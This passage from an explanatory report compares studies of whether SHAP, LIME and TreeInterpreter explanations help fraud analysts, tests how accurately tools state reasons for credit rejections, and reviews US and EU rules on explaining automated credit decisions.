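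Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts, the same merchant and 500 new purchases for each condition. They added two controls, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The last column of the table is the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions.

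| Analysts saw | 2021: correct | 2021: seconds per decision | 2022: correct | 2022: seconds per decision | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
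| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Data, score and random features | | | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

The studies' results differ most clearly on the effect of the score. It made the analysts faster in both, but less accurate in 2021 and more accurate in 2022. The main difference in design is the share of fraud. Jesus and colleagues used a sample in which half the purchases were fraudulent, whereas Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real rate of 15%. Analysts who expect little fraud will approve too many purchases when half are fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that this lowered accuracy in the first study.

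Accuracy is also a poor measure at the real fraud rate, because approving every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured lost revenue. They estimated that an approved fraud costs the merchant three times the value of the purchase, and a blocked legitimate purchase 0.8 times its value, including lost future sales. If all purchases had the same value, approving everything would lose 0.15 × 3 ÷ (0.85 × 4) = 13% of possible revenue. (The 4 is the sale itself plus expected future sales worth three times as much.) The analysts lost less than that in every condition. The score did not significantly reduce their losses, because it mainly reduced the number of legitimate purchases they blocked, which is the cheaper error.

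The two studies' findings on explanations are closer than they first appear. Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference between any explanation and the score alone, although Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that paper as finding a significant gain in accuracy from explanations. Analysts were 8.7 points more accurate with TreeSHAP, which is about 1.9 standard errors before any correction for testing several methods. This weakly suggests a gain, but the larger 2022 study did not confirm it. The difference there was −0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter also slowed the analysts down significantly.

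The analysts decided about as well with random and irrelevant features as with real explanations, although they noticed that something was wrong, reporting less confidence and rating the information much lower. With LIME they were sure of their decisions 36% of the time, compared with 24% with the score alone, but they were not significantly more accurate. The experiment shows that the analysts did not depend on the explanations for their decisions, perhaps because they could already see the evidence the model used. It cannot show which explanation is more faithful, since random features did as well as TreeSHAP.

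Both studies are limited by having only three analysts each and by running the conditions in a fixed order, from data alone to explanations. In the 2022 study, TreeSHAP was the first explanation and the random and irrelevant ones came last, so the analysts may have become better at ignoring explanations by then. An earlier medical study could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, because it gave five anaesthetists a prediction and a SHAP explanation together and compared them only with anaesthetists who had neither.

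Jesus and colleagues also counted how often the explanations named the same features. On average, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their six features, LIME and TreeSHAP 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5%. Two random lists of six from 111 features would share about 5%. Loecher and Qi found very high correlations between SHAP and Saabas values, but the analysts saw only the top six features, and almost half of those differed between TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. LIME's explanations used only 34 of the 111 features in total, and 90% of the explanations included the same feature. The analysts liked LIME least, possibly because its explanations varied so little from case to case.

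### Tests on credit models

A rejected applicant has no other evidence to go on, so the accuracy of the stated reasons matters more. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, an American non-profit research centre, to test tools that explain rejections. They used credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and several models, including logistic regression, XGBoost and neural networks. They treated 3,000 applicants as rejected because XGBoost put their probability of default above 10%. Tools from five companies and four open-source tools each named four features behind every rejection. Six of these nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME.

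Nobody knew the correct reasons, so the researchers ran two tests:

- *Nearest neighbour.* They found the person most similar to the rejected applicant on the four named features and checked the model's decision for that person. If the features explain the rejection, the model should reject the neighbour too.
- *Perturbation.* They changed the four features in the applicant's favour and checked how far the predicted risk fell and whether the model now approved the applicant.

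The table gives average results, with four randomly chosen features as a baseline.

| Source of the four features | Complex models: neighbours approved | Complex models: applicants approved after changes | Logistic regression: neighbours approved | Logistic regression: applicants approved after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
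| Random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

For the complex models, LIME's features were barely better than random ones, and changing them often moved the predicted risk in the wrong direction. For logistic regression, which has the linear form that LIME assumes, LIME did better than SHAP on the perturbation test. The results for complex models combine different types, so there is no separate figure for boosted trees.

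How the tools ranked the SHAP values also mattered. The four SHAP tools in the table chose the features with the largest positive values, which raised the predicted risk the most. The other two ranked features by absolute value, and 15% and 24% of their neighbours were approved. Ranking by absolute value can list a feature that counted in the applicant's favour, such as a long credit history, as a reason for the refusal.

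Like AXE, the nearest-neighbour test can score a duplicate feature highly even if the model never uses it. The perturbation test is stricter because the researchers also changed the feature most correlated with each named feature. For every complex model, changing the features with the largest positive SHAP values reduced the predicted risk more than changing their correlated partners did. The same was true of LIME's features for only 56% of the complex models. This is good evidence that those SHAP tools found features the models used, not just features correlated with them.

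Even with the best tool, changing the four features led to approval for only 15% of applicants. The models had hundreds of features, and many applicants were far from the threshold. A correct list of four main reasons can therefore be almost useless as advice. Applicants would also have seen a less detailed list, because lenders usually translate features into broad reasons such as insufficient income, a step the study did not test.

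Tools that did well on these tests tended to name the same features, which overlapped little with those named by the tools that did badly. When the good tools disagreed about a complex model, Blattner and Spiess found that grouping related features resolved most of the disagreement. For example, if one tool named mortgage payments 30 days late and another named payments 60 days late, both would appear in a letter as "mortgage delinquency".

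### What American lenders must tell applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal or for worse terms. Official guidance discourages listing more than four. The rules do not prescribe a method for finding the reasons or require lenders to say whether an applicant's value for a given factor was too high or too low.

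US rules on adverse action notices require some faithfulness to the model. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, the notice must accurately describe the features the lender considered, but need not state how or why a feature counted. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* points out that conditional SHAP can give a nonzero value to a feature that the trees never use, so a lender that took its reasons from these values could break this rule.

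Lenders also choose the comparison group. Official guidance lets them compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark or with the average of all applicants, or use another method that gives similar results. As the simulated credit-bureau example showed, this choice can turn a point in an applicant's favour into a reason for refusal. Two lenders with the same model could both follow the guidance and give the same applicant different reasons.

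Lenders that use complex models still have these duties. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they must validate the accuracy of explanation methods that only approximate a model. It did not say how or set a minimum score. The two tests by Blattner and Spiess are one way to check accuracy. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the statutes and the regulations under them, so it does not depend on the circular.

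### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15 gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22, which concerned an Austrian customer who was denied a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check.

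The Court held that the company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. Handing over a formula or an algorithm is not enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

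The words "actually applied" come closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in the American rules. An explanation of a surrogate alone would be hard to reconcile with them, unless the surrogate matched the model for that person. The Court also suggested it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is the furniture question. SHAP values do not provide the answer, but a company can get it exactly for a tree ensemble by changing the data and running the model again.

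Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems a separate right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers systems that assess creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. The article does not mention feature attributions or fidelity, and a company could satisfy much of it by describing how staff use the score. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as credit scoring.

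Banking supervisors have been sceptical of explanation methods. *Managing Explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, warns that these methods can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that supervisors could accept a model that is harder to explain if it performs better and the bank manages the risks well. That would help a bank justify a large ensemble to its supervisor, but it would not change a declined applicant's right to an explanation.
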